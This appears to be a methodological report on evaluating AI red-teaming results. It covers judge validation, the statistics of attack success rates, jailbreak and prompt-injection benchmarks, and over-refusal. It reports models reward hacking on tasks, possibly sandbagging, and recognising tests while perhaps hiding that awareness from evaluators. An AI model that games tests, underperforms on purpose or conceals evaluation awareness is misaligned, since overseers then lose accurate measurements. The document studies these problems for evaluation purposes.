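An automated test can be no more reliable than its judge. To validate a judge, people label a sample of responses without seeing its verdicts, and the evaluator compares the two sets of labels. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, recommend sorting the results into a table of correct and incorrect decisions. For 400 responses, it might look like this:

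| | Judge finds a failure | Judge finds no failure |
|---|---|---|
| Humans find a failure | 80 | 20 |
| Humans find no failure | 30 | 270 |

This judge catches 80% of the real failures, and 73% of the responses it flags are real failures. It agrees with the human labels 87.5% of the time, but this figure can be misleading when failures are rare. If only four of the 400 responses were harmful, a judge that never flagged anything would match the human labels 99% of the time. An evaluator can also use the table to correct a measured success rate for the judge's errors.

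The sample must include responses that the judge passed. Perez and colleagues consider missed failures worse than false alarms, because people can recheck flagged responses but have no reason to look at the others. Lowering the judge's threshold catches more failures but also causes more false alarms. The human labels need checking too, because if two experts often disagree about the same responses, the criteria are probably too vague for a judge model to apply reliably.

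A judge that works well on ordinary responses may still fail once an attacker trains against it. Beutel and colleagues warn that the attacker can earn its reward by exploiting a weakness in the judge instead of in the target, a form of reward hacking. The evaluator should also have people label responses from late in the training, when the attacker may have found the judge's mistakes.

The judge must also check whether each attack achieved its specific goal. In the OpenAI experiments, a general filter for harmful content counted 79% of the full method's attacks as successful. When the researchers checked each attack against its assigned goal, the figure was only 3%. The attacker had mostly produced whatever set off the filter, regardless of the goal. Most of these attacks did expose harmful output, but they provide little evidence about whether the target would help with the specific harms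 being tested.

Using related models as attacker, target and judge is also a problem because they may share the same weaknesses. Perez and colleagues used versions of one model, Gopher, for all three. If the training data rarely mentioned a certain group of people, the attacker might seldom ask about that group and the judge might overlook insults against it. The measured failure rate for such insults would then be low even though the test hardly covered them.

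Mixing models from different developers reduces this risk. Researchers testing Claude Mythos Preview with *Petri* used models from two providers as investigators and models from three as judges, then averaged the scores. Averaging helps most when the judges make different mistakes. Models trained on much the same text may still share some mistakes, so even a mixed panel needs a check against human labels.

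### Automated attacks and human testers

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson et al., 2025) compared automated and manual attacks using data from Crucible, an online platform where people practise attacking AI systems. The data covered 1,674 users and 30 challenges, such as getting a model to reveal a secret. Users who automated at least part of their attack solved the challenge 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked by hand. Automated sessions averaged about 472 attempts and manual ones eight. Among successful attacks, the median time was 1.5 minutes for manual ones and 11.6 minutes for automated ones.

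These figures are good evidence that persistence helps. One automated session failed 613 times before it succeeded, and few people would have kept going that long. But the gap does not isolate the effect of automation, because users chose their own methods. People who write scripts may be better attackers, and they had little reason to automate a challenge they could solve in a few minutes. It is also uncertain which sessions were automated. The researchers used two language models to identify them, and one flagged 580 while the other flagged 881. Much of the automation was probably ordinary scripting, so the study is weaker evidence about trained attacker models.

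Comparing human and automated red teaming by success rate can understate either one. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) points out that participants in open competitions range from experts to beginners, so their average success rate can make human testing look weaker than it is. Automated methods may make orders of magnitude more attempts than people, so success per attempt can understate the performance of a method that finds more flaws in less time.

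Automation allows much broader testing than manual red teaming. For example, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested two Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests using four families of automated attack. A human team could hardly cover that many requests by hand, and would have to start again for the next model.

The evidence on whether automated red teaming finds new attacks is more mixed. OpenAI says its Atlas attacker found strategies that had not appeared in its human red-teaming campaign or in outside reports, but it does not say how many of the human testers' attacks the system missed. Perez and colleagues found that one of their trained attackers wrote questions that were about as varied and difficult as those of paid human testers. *AutoRedTeamer* (2025) tested a system that can use attacks devised by people and also invent its own.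 The system succeeded 75% of the time with only the human attacks, 78% with only its own, and more than 80% with both. This modest gain suggests that the two sources do not overlap completely.

Automation makes some tests easier to repeat. A provider can run a saved set of attacks on every new model, but a new search for attacks may turn out differently each time. Beutel and colleagues trained one of the earlier methods three times, and its success rate averaged 69% with a spread of 42 percentage points. A single run can therefore make a model look much safer or less safe than another run would. Srivastava and colleagues recommend repeating the test and reporting results across runs.

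*Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that automation should support human judgement and help testers develop their skills, not replace them. One reason is that an automated judge can only apply criteria that somebody has thought to give it. A judge that checked the words for harmful content would probably have missed GPT-4o's imitation of users' voices, which human testers caught.

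## How to read an attack success rate

An attack success rate is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attacks. To interpret one, a reader has to know what counted as one attack, how many tries the attacker had, what resources the attacker could use and how the judge recognised a success. Changing any of these can turn a low rate into a high one, even if the model stays the same.

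### What the percentage counts

Suppose a tester wants a model to carry out 100 harmful tasks. The tester writes two prompts for each task and sends each prompt five times, making 1,000 attempts. Thirty attempts succeed, and these involve 18 of the 200 prompts and 12 of the 100 tasks.

| Unit | Successes | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt | 30 | 1,000 | 3% |
| Prompt | 18 | 200 | 9% |
| Task | 12 | 100 | 12% |

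All three rates are correct. The rate per attempt indicates how much work an attacker has to do, while the rate per task shows how many goals a persistent attacker can reach.

The gap can be much larger in practice. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public competition in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their policies. Just over 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3.4%. When the researchers tested a subset of the attacks on each model, one query was enough to trigger 20% to 60% of the kinds of forbidden behaviour, and ten queries were enough for nearly all of them in most models. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou presents similar results from Gray Swan Arena, a public red-teaming platform, both as a 100% success rate and as one violation in every 25 chats. Both figures can be true because they measure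 success in different units.

The attacker's resources include time, money, skill and access to the system. A difference in access alone can turn a low success rate into a high one. VentureBeat, citing the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, reports that prompt injection failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, 17.8% of attacks worked on the first attempt and 78.6% worked within 200 attempts. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

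An attack success rate also depends on how success is judged. *INFUSE* (2026), a prompt injection benchmark, reports an average rate of 19.6% with a language model as judge and 15.4% with a rule-based check.

### Repeated tries

Most attackers can try more than once. If every try has the same probability of success, *p*, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is:

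**1 − (1 − p)ᵏ**

Here 1 − *p* is the chance that one try fails, and raising it to the power *k* gives the chance that all *k* tries fail. With *p* = 0.5%, 100 tries all fail about 61% of the time, so the attacker has about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once.

This calculation can be badly wrong when some tasks are easier to attack than others. Suppose half the tasks have a success probability of 1% per try and the other half can't be attacked at all. The average is still 0.5%, but the results diverge as the number of tries grows:

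| Tries per task | Every task at 0.5% | Half at 1%, half at zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 4.9% | 4.8% |
| 100 | 39% | 32% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 50% |

After 1,000 tries, the attacker has broken nearly all the vulnerable tasks, and further tries on the others are wasted. When tasks differ in vulnerability, putting their average success rate into the formula always overstates the effect of repeated tries, as long as the tries on each task are independent.

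According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong prompt injections against the model in a test by the security firm Gray Swan succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would be 38% within ten attempts and 99% within 100. The measured rates were probably lower because the model resisted some attacks much better than others.

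Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, replace the single value of *p* with a beta distribution, a curve that describes how success probabilities vary between prompts. They show that, once the number of tries is fairly large, the share of prompts that remain unbroken follows a simple rule:

**unbroken after N tries = unbroken after n tries × (n / N)^α**

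The exponent α comes from the test data. A small α means that many prompts almost never work, so the attacker's success rate rises slowly with extra attempts. In the Opus 4.5 figures, the unbroken share fell from 66.4% after ten attempts to 37% after 100. That is a factor of 0.56, which corresponds to an α of about 0.25. If the same factor applied to the next tenfold increase, about 21% would remain unbroken after 1,000 attempts, and the success rate would be about 79%. This is only an illustration, because a proper estimate needs the number of successes for each prompt.

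With 100 tries per prompt, Feng and colleagues could predict the success rate at 1,000 tries with an average error of less than two percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method. They also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of tries. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack was less successful than another on the first try but more successful by the 15th. A provider that measures only first tries may therefore misjudge which attack is the greater threat.

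### When every attack fails

After 300 failed attacks, as noted earlier, the true success rate could still be 1%. This is the usual 95% upper bound, the success probability at which *n* failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a convenient approximation for large *n*:

**upper bound ≈ 3 / n**

An attacker with a 1% chance of success per try has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries. So even if all 300 attacks in a test fail, the model could still be one that a persistent attacker would usually break.

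The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. If these were a random sample of scenarios, the upper bound on the attack success rate would be about 2.3%. That is a very good result, but 129 scenarios are too few to show that the problem is solved.

Tests need far more prompts to detect rare harms. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how many prompts a test needs so that a model with a given harm rate has less than a 5% chance of passing without a failure. The test needs 299 prompts for a harm rate of 1%, 2,995 for 0.1% and 29,956 for 0.01%. The largest of the eight test suites Kaur examined had 2,100 prompts. For the rarest and most catastrophic harms, Kaur recommends relying on other kinds of evidence instead of building ever larger benchmarks.

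The 3/*n* rule assumes that the attempts are independent, that they come at random from a stable population of attacks, and that the judge misses no successes. An adaptive attacker breaks the first two assumptions. The attacker learns from each refusal, so the 200th attempt may be much more likely to succeed than the first. The attacker also looks for the weakest point, and an average over the tester's prompts may reveal little about it.

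Kaur therefore counts an entire adaptive campaign as one trial, even if the tester sent 100 prompts. A second trial would have to start from scratch, with a different tester or random seed and no information from the first. If three 100-prompt campaigns all fail, the exact 95% upper bound on the success rate per campaign is 63%, because at that rate all three would still fail about one time in twenty. Counting the 300 prompts as separate trials would give a bound of 1%.

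A failed campaign can be strong evidence that a model is acceptable if the campaign would probably have broken an unsafe one. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a campaign breaks 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of acceptable ones, so it is nine times as likely to fail against an acceptable model as against an unsafe one. If it instead broke 85% of acceptable models, it would be only 1.5 times as likely to fail against an acceptable model, and a failure would be much weaker evidence.

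Evaluators can estimate the first of these rates by running the campaign on a positive control, a model they know has the flaw. Kaur notes that laboratories often build such models but almost never report how well their attacks work on them. The second rate is harder to estimate because it requires a model they have good reason to consider acceptable.

### Uncertainty and similar prompts

Rates above zero also need a confidence interval, a range that shows how much the result could vary by chance. Suppose 15 of 300 independent prompts succeed against one model and 9 of 300 against another. The rates are 5% and 3%, but the 95% interval for the first runs from about 3% to 8%. The difference could easily be due to chance.

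Comparing two models' harm rates takes much more data than finding an upper bound for one. Kaur calculates that a tester would need about 3,700 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. With AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful prompts, the tester would detect the improvement only 23% of the time.

Similar prompts make the uncertainty greater. Test writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that resists one of them is likely to resist the others. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

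**design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ**

Here *m* is the average number of prompts in a group, and ρ is the correlation between results within a group, from 0 for none to 1 for identical results. Suppose 300 prompts come from 30 templates with ten prompts each, and ρ is 0.1. The design effect is 1.9, so the 300 prompts contain about as much information as 158 independent ones. If none of them succeeds, the upper bound on the success rate is roughly 1.9% instead of 1%. If ρ were 1, the prompts would contain only as much information as 30 independent ones, and the bound would be about 10%. Kaur treats this correction as an approximation and recommends a statistical model that includes the correlation directly.

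Sampling several answers to the same prompt creates the same problem. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which Kaur discusses, reports a test of 328 prompts with five responses each. Four prompts, or 1.2%, produced a response that the judge considered more harmful than a standard refusal, with an interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. Dividing four by the 1,640 responses would give a misleading 0.24%, because a flagged prompt could produce several bad responses. One flagged prompt disrupted the model in about half of its samples. The model card doesn't give the total number of bad responses, so readers can't calculate the rate per response.

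### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

A judge that makes mistakes gives a measured success rate, *q*, that differs from the true rate, *p*. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge recognises. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. An evaluator can estimate the true rate with this formula:

**p = (q − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)**

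The formula follows from the two ways an attack can be counted as a success. The judge correctly flags a share TPR of the real successes and wrongly flags a share FPR of the failures, so *q* = TPR × *p* + FPR × (1 − *p*). If the measured rate *q* is 4%, the TPR is 80% and the FPR is 2%, the estimated true rate *p* is 0.02 / 0.78, or about 2.6%. Nearly half of the reported successes in this example are false alarms, even though the judge wrongly flags only one failed attack in 50.

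Low success rates are particularly sensitive to false alarms. The judge in the earlier table of 400 responses also had a TPR of 80%, but its FPR was 10%. If an evaluator measured a success rate of 4% with that judge, the formula would give a negative number, because false alarms alone should have produced a rate of about 10%. The evaluator would then know that the labelled sample did not represent the test, or that chance had distorted one of the figures.

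*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapts this correction from work on imperfect diagnostic tests. It stresses that the confidence interval must include the uncertainty about the judge's error rates. For example, if people check 300 failed attacks and the judge wrongly counted six as successes, the estimated FPR is 2%, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.7% to 4.3%. If the measured attack success rate is 4%, the true rate could then be anywhere from zero to about 4%. Running more attacks would not help much, because the uncertainty comes mainly from the human-labelled sample.

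A judge's errors can also make one model look safer than another. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, describe two systems that each have a true attack success rate of 50%. The judge is 80% accurate on both, but it makes more false alarms on one and misses more successes on the other, so the measured rates are 60% and 46%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore advises evaluators not to use the same judge error rates for every model without justification.

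In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, and OpenAI found Claude less resistant to jailbreaks than its own models. Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?* reports that, according to a manual review, the automatic scoring may have unfairly penalised Claude's more nuanced refusals. eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other's AI* adds that the results were similar once certain error margins were considered.

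### What a success costs

An attack that works once in 200 tries may still be cheap. If every try has the same cost and the same probability of success, the average cost per success is:

**cost per success = cost per try / p**

Suppose each attempt costs $0.02 and succeeds 0.5% of the time, so an attacker spends an average of $4 per success. This average can hide large differences between tasks. If half the tasks have a 1% success rate and the other half cannot be attacked, a success costs $2 on the vulnerable tasks and is impossible on the others, however much the attacker spends.

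The cost per try should include the risk of losing an account. At $0.02 per try and a 0.5% success rate, each success costs $4. If 5% of tries lead to a ban and a new account costs $10, bans add an average of $0.50 per try and raise the cost per success to $104, with no change in the success rate. This is one reason to test monitoring and enforcement as well as refusals.

The cost of developing a reusable attack has to be spread over all the requests that use it. UK AISI's experts needed six hours to develop their universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. If an expert's time costs $200 an hour, that is $1,200. Over 1,000 harmful requests, it comes to $1.20 each, plus the cost of sending the requests. An estimate based on the success rate during development would greatly overstate the cost of attacking the model.

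### False refusals

A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero, but nobody can use it. Any claim about robustness should therefore include the false-refusal rate, the share of legitimate requests that the model or its safeguards reject.

Suppose a service receives one million legitimate requests and 1,000 harmful ones. A new filter lowers the attack success rate from 5% to 3% and raises the false-refusal rate from 1% to 2%. It prevents 20 harmful answers but blocks another 10,000 legitimate requests. This may be a good trade if the harmful answers concern biological weapons, but a poor one if they are mildly offensive jokes.

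Real models show the same trade-off. In the cross-company test, o3 was the hardest OpenAI model to misuse, but heise online's *Jailbreak or drug lab?* reports that it also rejected too many questions. Anthropic found that, in its coding product, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious cyber requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones.

The legitimate requests in such a test should include difficult cases. A model that answers every question about cooking may still refuse to help a security professional fix a vulnerability. For agents, the evaluator should also check whether the model completes its assigned task. *INFUSE*, for example, reports refusals and completed tasks alongside attack success.

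### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates are unsound. They say a comparison is meaningful only if the rates estimate quantities that make sense to compare and each test measures its quantity accurately. A confidence interval cannot fix a failure of either condition, because it only covers random variation.

Their main example of the first problem is an earlier study that compared two ways of attacking Meta's Llama 2. The new method had a success rate of 89% and the older one 31%. However, the new method selected the best of 392 responses to each harmful request, while the older one got only one. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries.

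Chouldechova and colleagues then tested the effect of repetition alone. They sent each harmful request 50 times, without a jailbreak, to a smaller version of Llama 2 with the randomness of its answers turned up. The model complied at least once with 83% of the requests. Another study had reported 88% for the best of its 17 jailbreaks on this model with a similar number of tries. The judges were not identical, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable either, but the jailbreak may have added very little.

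The second condition fails when the test prompts are not really harmful. One set of 160 supposedly forbidden requests included a question about using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues found that only one of the ten requests in the set's political activities category would clearly lead to a violation of OpenAI's policy if the model complied. Seven were borderline and two were clearly harmless. A high success rate on such requests is poor evidence that a model is unsafe.

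Kaur accepts these criticisms but argues that some people conclude too much from them. Finding an upper bound for one model's harm rate is easier than ranking two models, so a benchmark can be good enough for the first purpose but not the second. That distinction seems right. Chouldechova and colleagues also limit their argument to measurement, since a red team can find a serious flaw without calculating any rate.

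The published attack success rates for Claude Opus 4.5 look contradictory. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) reports a rate of 0.5%, the lowest of 13 models in a public competition. The Gray Swan benchmark mentioned earlier gives 4.7% for one attempt and 63% within 100 attempts.

The number of attempts explains much of the gap. The competition's rate is an average over individual attempts, whereas the 63% counts a success at any point in 100 attempts. If every attempt independently had a 0.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 39%. But the rates for a single attempt also differ by a factor of nine, so the number of attempts can't explain the whole gap.

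The two success rates probably differ partly because of the quality of the attacks. The competition received 272,000 attempts from 464 people, and its average includes their unsuccessful experiments. The benchmark used attacks that The Decoder describes as "very strong". The competition also defined success more strictly, requiring the agent to follow the attacker's instructions and conceal this from the user. The tasks differed as well, and the published figures don't show how much each factor contributed.

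Sources disagree about where the higher rates were measured. VentureBeat attributes them to coding environments, and The Decoder to Gray Swan's benchmark. The Decoder is probably right. Anthropic's card lists that benchmark under tool use and covers coding in a separate section. VentureBeat's own later comparison of system cards also lists one, ten and 100 attempts for the benchmark, but one and 200 for coding.

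For a fair comparison, one evaluator should test all the models with the same tasks, attacker resources, number of tries and definition of success. The evaluator should also check the judge's accuracy separately on each model's outputs. Reports should describe the test conditions. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* says evaluators should disclose which system they tested, its tools and harness, how they elicited its capabilities, what resources they had and how they validated the results.

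Even a well-controlled test may not show which model is safest overall. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) tested a group of closed models with both single messages and longer conversations, and the two tests ranked the models differently. A deployer should give more weight to the test that resembles its own use.

Some published figures come close to a fair comparison. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes a benchmark in which attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Because both models were tested on the same benchmark with the same number of attempts, these figures are much more informative to compare than figures from the two companies' separate tests.

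Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* now publishes results for many developers in one place, and its tests of safeguards against chemical and biological misuse cover 54 models. Gray Swan keeps the test items private and states what the rate measures, which for these tests is the chance that a single attempt breaks the safeguards. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best on prompt injection, with a rate of 2.3% within 15 attacks, and that Anthropic's models were close behind. The 2.0% reported for Opus 5 in July would have put it ahead of Argon. The tracker may have used a different version of the test or left Opus 5 out, so the July figure can't simply be added to the new ranking.

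## What can make a test result misleading

A provider can still draw the wrong conclusion about its model after counting its attempts correctly, validating its judge and reporting a sensible confidence interval. The test may have ended too early to measure what the model can do. The model may have found a shortcut, recognised that it was being tested or refused the tasks. The tasks may be faulty, or so unlike real use that the score has little relevance outside the test.

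| Problem | Effect on a capability score | Risk for a safety decision |
|---|---|---|
| Weak elicitation | Too low | The provider overlooks a dangerous ability |
| Reward hacking | Too high if it counts as success | The shortcut may itself be dangerous behaviour |
| Sandbagging | Too low | The model hides an ability on purpose |
| Refusals | Too low | Anyone who gets past the refusals can still use the ability |
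| Contamination | Too high | The provider mistakes memory for skill or safety |
| Broken tasks | Too low or too high | Errors hide the real difference between models |

A provider that wants to rule out a dangerous ability should worry most about errors that lower the score, because it would use a low score to justify a release.

### Weak elicitation

An AI agent works through a task in many steps, using the tools, memory and retries that its harness supplies. Its budget limits how long it can continue, and evaluators often set that budget in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. If the budget runs out too early, the test records a failure on a task that the agent might have completed.

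The token budget a model is given can greatly affect its test result. UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. One range required a 32-step attack on a corporate network and the other a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and the institute saw no plateau. The person running the model needed no particular technical skill to get this improvement.

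Performance rose with the logarithm of the budget, so each tenfold increase added about the same amount. On such a curve, doubling the budget brings only about 30% of the gain from a tenfold increase. An evaluator who doubles the budget and sees a small improvement could easily conclude that the model is near its limit.

Narrower tasks show the same pattern. UK AISI found that models solved about 8% of the tasks in its cybersecurity suite only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens, and some tasks took up to 50 million. UK AISI also tested Claude Mythos Preview with 100 million tokens and expected a larger budget to improve the results further.

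The harness can also affect a score. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 did better on long cyber tasks when the harness used compaction, which preserves the relevant parts of earlier work as a run gets longer. The number of attempts can change a score even more. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* says that Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72.

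An evaluator can check for weak elicitation by raising the budget and trying other harnesses until the score stops improving. The evaluator should also read the failed runs to see whether the model lacked the ability or got stuck on something trivial. METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI agents, published guidelines for such checks, based on which kinds of failure seemed easy to fix with more elicitation (METR, 2024). It called the guidelines "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" because it had not confirmed by experiment that the kinds of failure behave as it expected.

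Even thorough checks cannot establish the most a model can do, since a score may level off with one harness and rise again with the next. OpenAI recommends reporting a result as a lower bound if performance is still improving when the evaluator stops. Too much tuning can cause the opposite error, a score that overstates the model's capability. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, written by government bodies from nine countries and the EU, warns that elicitation can overfit. An evaluator who keeps adjusting prompts on the same questions may end up with prompts that work only on those questions. Tuning on one set of tasks and measuring on another reduces this risk.

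The right harness also depends on the claim being tested. To find the most a model can do, an evaluator should adapt the harness to that model. To compare two models, the evaluator should use the same harness or set of harnesses for both. A safeguard test needs a harness that a realistic attacker could build. For its universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5, UK AISI used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a harness that could reuse the attack throughout long tasks. Testing only simple prompts would have understated the weakness. OpenAI points out that a test can also exaggerate the danger if it gives the attacker an unrealistically large budget.

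### Reward hacking

An agent may earn a passing score without doing the work, for example by finding the answer in a hidden file or exploiting an error in the scoring program. METR's time-horizon estimates show how much this can matter. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%.

According to OpenAI, GPT-5.4's results at first suggested a time horizon of about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of its successes came from reward hacking. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about six hours.

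The problem was worse with GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) warns that its measurement of the model depends heavily on how it detects and treats cheating. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) gives the estimated task length as 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. The higher figure is beyond the range in which METR considers its test reliable, so it is poor evidence that the model can complete tasks of that length.

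How evaluators treat cheating can make a big difference to a test result. Suppose a model attempts 20 tasks of the same length. It solves eight honestly, cheats on six and fails the other six.

| Treatment of cheating | Successes | Tasks counted | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 8 | 20 | 40% |
| Leave out | 8 | 14 | 57% |
| Count as success | 14 | 20 | 70% |

These tasks are longer than the model's 50% time horizon under the first treatment but not under the other two. The first treatment may underestimate the model, which might have solved some tasks honestly if no shortcut had existed. Leaving out the six cases assumes that the model would have done about as well on them as on the rest. That is doubtful, because a model may be most likely to cheat on tasks it can't solve. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. An evaluator should publish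 the result under more than one treatment, as METR did for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Reviewers can look for shortcuts in the record of each run, and reading the model's reasoning helps. METR had access to GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning for this evaluation. But reviewers may overlook an unfamiliar shortcut, and a model can use one without mentioning it. An undetected shortcut would count as an honest success in every row of the table.

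It is better to remove the opportunity for cheating before the test. In advice reported by Business Standard, Anthropic identifies three common causes of cheating: predictable questions, answers exposed in the test environment, and graders that reward superficial compliance.

### Evaluation awareness and sandbagging

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, or apparent recognition, that it is being tested. It can make results misleading if the model then behaves better than it would in real use or deliberately underperforms (known as sandbagging). A model might sandbag because someone instructed it to, or to avoid consequences it expects from a high score.

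Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, checked whether GPT-5.5 would sandbag, or deliberately underperform. The model understood that high scores might lead developers to remove some of its knowledge or block its deployment, but it still answered nearly every question correctly. *GPT5.5 released*, a forum discussion that quotes OpenAI's system card, reports accuracy of 100% on two versions of one sandbagging test and 99.6% on another, where the model had an incentive to score below 50%.

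The model's written reasoning makes this result harder to interpret. On the second test, 52% of the samples with an incentive to sandbag showed moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected an alignment test, compared with none of the samples without the incentive. In some cases, the model explicitly identified the exercise as a test of sandbagging or deception. Its good behaviour in those samples is weak evidence of what it would do if it believed the consequences were real.

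The other 48% of samples, in which GPT-5.5 showed little or no suspicion of a test, provide better evidence. Even if all the wrong answers came from these samples, the model would still have answered about 99% of them correctly, so it probably did not sandbag on them. It may still have recognised the test in more cases than its reasoning revealed.

Apollo Research raised the same problem with GPT-5.6 Sol. It cautioned that fewer written signs of evaluation awareness could mean either that the model recognises tests less often or that its awareness is harder for evaluators to see. Forkast concludes that the model has learned to hide its awareness. It bases this on the finding that GPT-5.6 Sol reasons about grading criteria more often than its predecessor at the same reasoning effort. That gives some reason for suspicion, but a model can think about how its answer will be graded without hiding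 that it knows it is being tested. Apollo found no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the comparison models.

Providers also look for sandbagging in their ordinary capability tests. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic had a model search 1,000 randomly sampled transcripts from its dangerous-capability evaluations for sandbagging or refusals. The transcripts came from the final model and two partly trained versions. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, objects that this approach relies on the model revealing its intentions in its visible reasoning. Anthropic argued that a model would be unlikely to sandbag without ever mentioning it. This seems reasonable for current models, but the check would fail when it matters most, against a model that was good at hiding its intentions.

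Another remedy is to make tests more realistic. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic now bases some scenarios on real internal transcripts and runs them on realistic infrastructure. But Anthropic acknowledges in its 2026 Risk Report that its measures of evaluation awareness are imperfect and that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. A low measured rate of awareness is therefore weak evidence that a model didn't recognise a test.

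### Refusals, contamination and broken tasks

A model that refuses a question usually gets the same score as one that doesn't know the answer. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in two of its biology tests. On the questions they answered, both scored higher than the unreleased model SecureBio was evaluating.

Evaluators can correct for refusals by scoring only the questions a model answered, but the corrected score is accurate only if the refused questions are about as difficult for the model as the others. This is far from certain, since a biology model may refuse mainly the most specialised questions. Suppose a model refuses 120 of 200 questions and correctly answers 48 of the other 80. Its raw score is 24% and its corrected score is 60%, but its true ability could be anywhere from 24%, if it knew none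 of the answers to the refused questions, to 84%, if it knew all of them.

If refusals could make a test result misleading, the better solution is to test a version of the model without them. METR, for example, received both a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol and the final one. The evaluator still has to check that removing the refusals did not change the model's other abilities. If no such version is available, the report should at least give the number of refusals.

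Contamination can raise a model's score without improving its ability. The test questions or close variants may appear in its training data, or an agent may find the answers online during the test. In a safety test, a model may refuse a well-known harmful prompt but comply with the same request in different words.

In OpenAI's check on Astra's ExploitBench score, described earlier, Astra again did much better than its predecessor on a new set of 20 flaws. This suggests that contamination did not explain the whole improvement. A test this small can reveal a large difference between two models but is too imprecise to measure a modest one.

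Evaluators can also check whether a model reproduces details of a task before solving it. This may reveal that the model has memorised the task, but a model that fails to reproduce the details may still have seen it. Private questions offer better protection, but the evaluator usually has to send them to the provider's servers to run the test, so the protection then depends on what the provider does with them.

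Some tasks are broken. OpenAI mentions wrong reference answers, missing files, unreliable services and scoring rules that reject a correct solution because of an unstated requirement. Suppose ten of 100 tasks are impossible to solve, and two models score 81% and 87%. The first model failed three times as many solvable tasks as the second (nine against three), but the raw scores show 19 failures against 13.

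Evaluators can find broken tasks by solving each one in the same environment as the model and confirming that the scorer accepts a correct answer. Tasks that every model fails and difficult tasks that weak models solve deserve particular attention. If evaluators inspect only the failures, they will correct errors that lower scores but miss those that raise them.

### Does the result apply outside the test?

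A task can work correctly and still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure, and external validity is the degree to which its results hold under real conditions. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to demonstrate external validity, among other criteria.

UK AISI's test of Mythos Preview shows the problem with construct validity. The model failed to complete Cooling Tower, a cyber range meant to test attacks on operational technology (the systems that control industrial equipment). It got stuck on the range's ordinary IT systems, so, as the institute notes, the failure doesn't necessarily show that the model is bad at attacking industrial equipment. Someone who read only the final score could easily conclude that it is.

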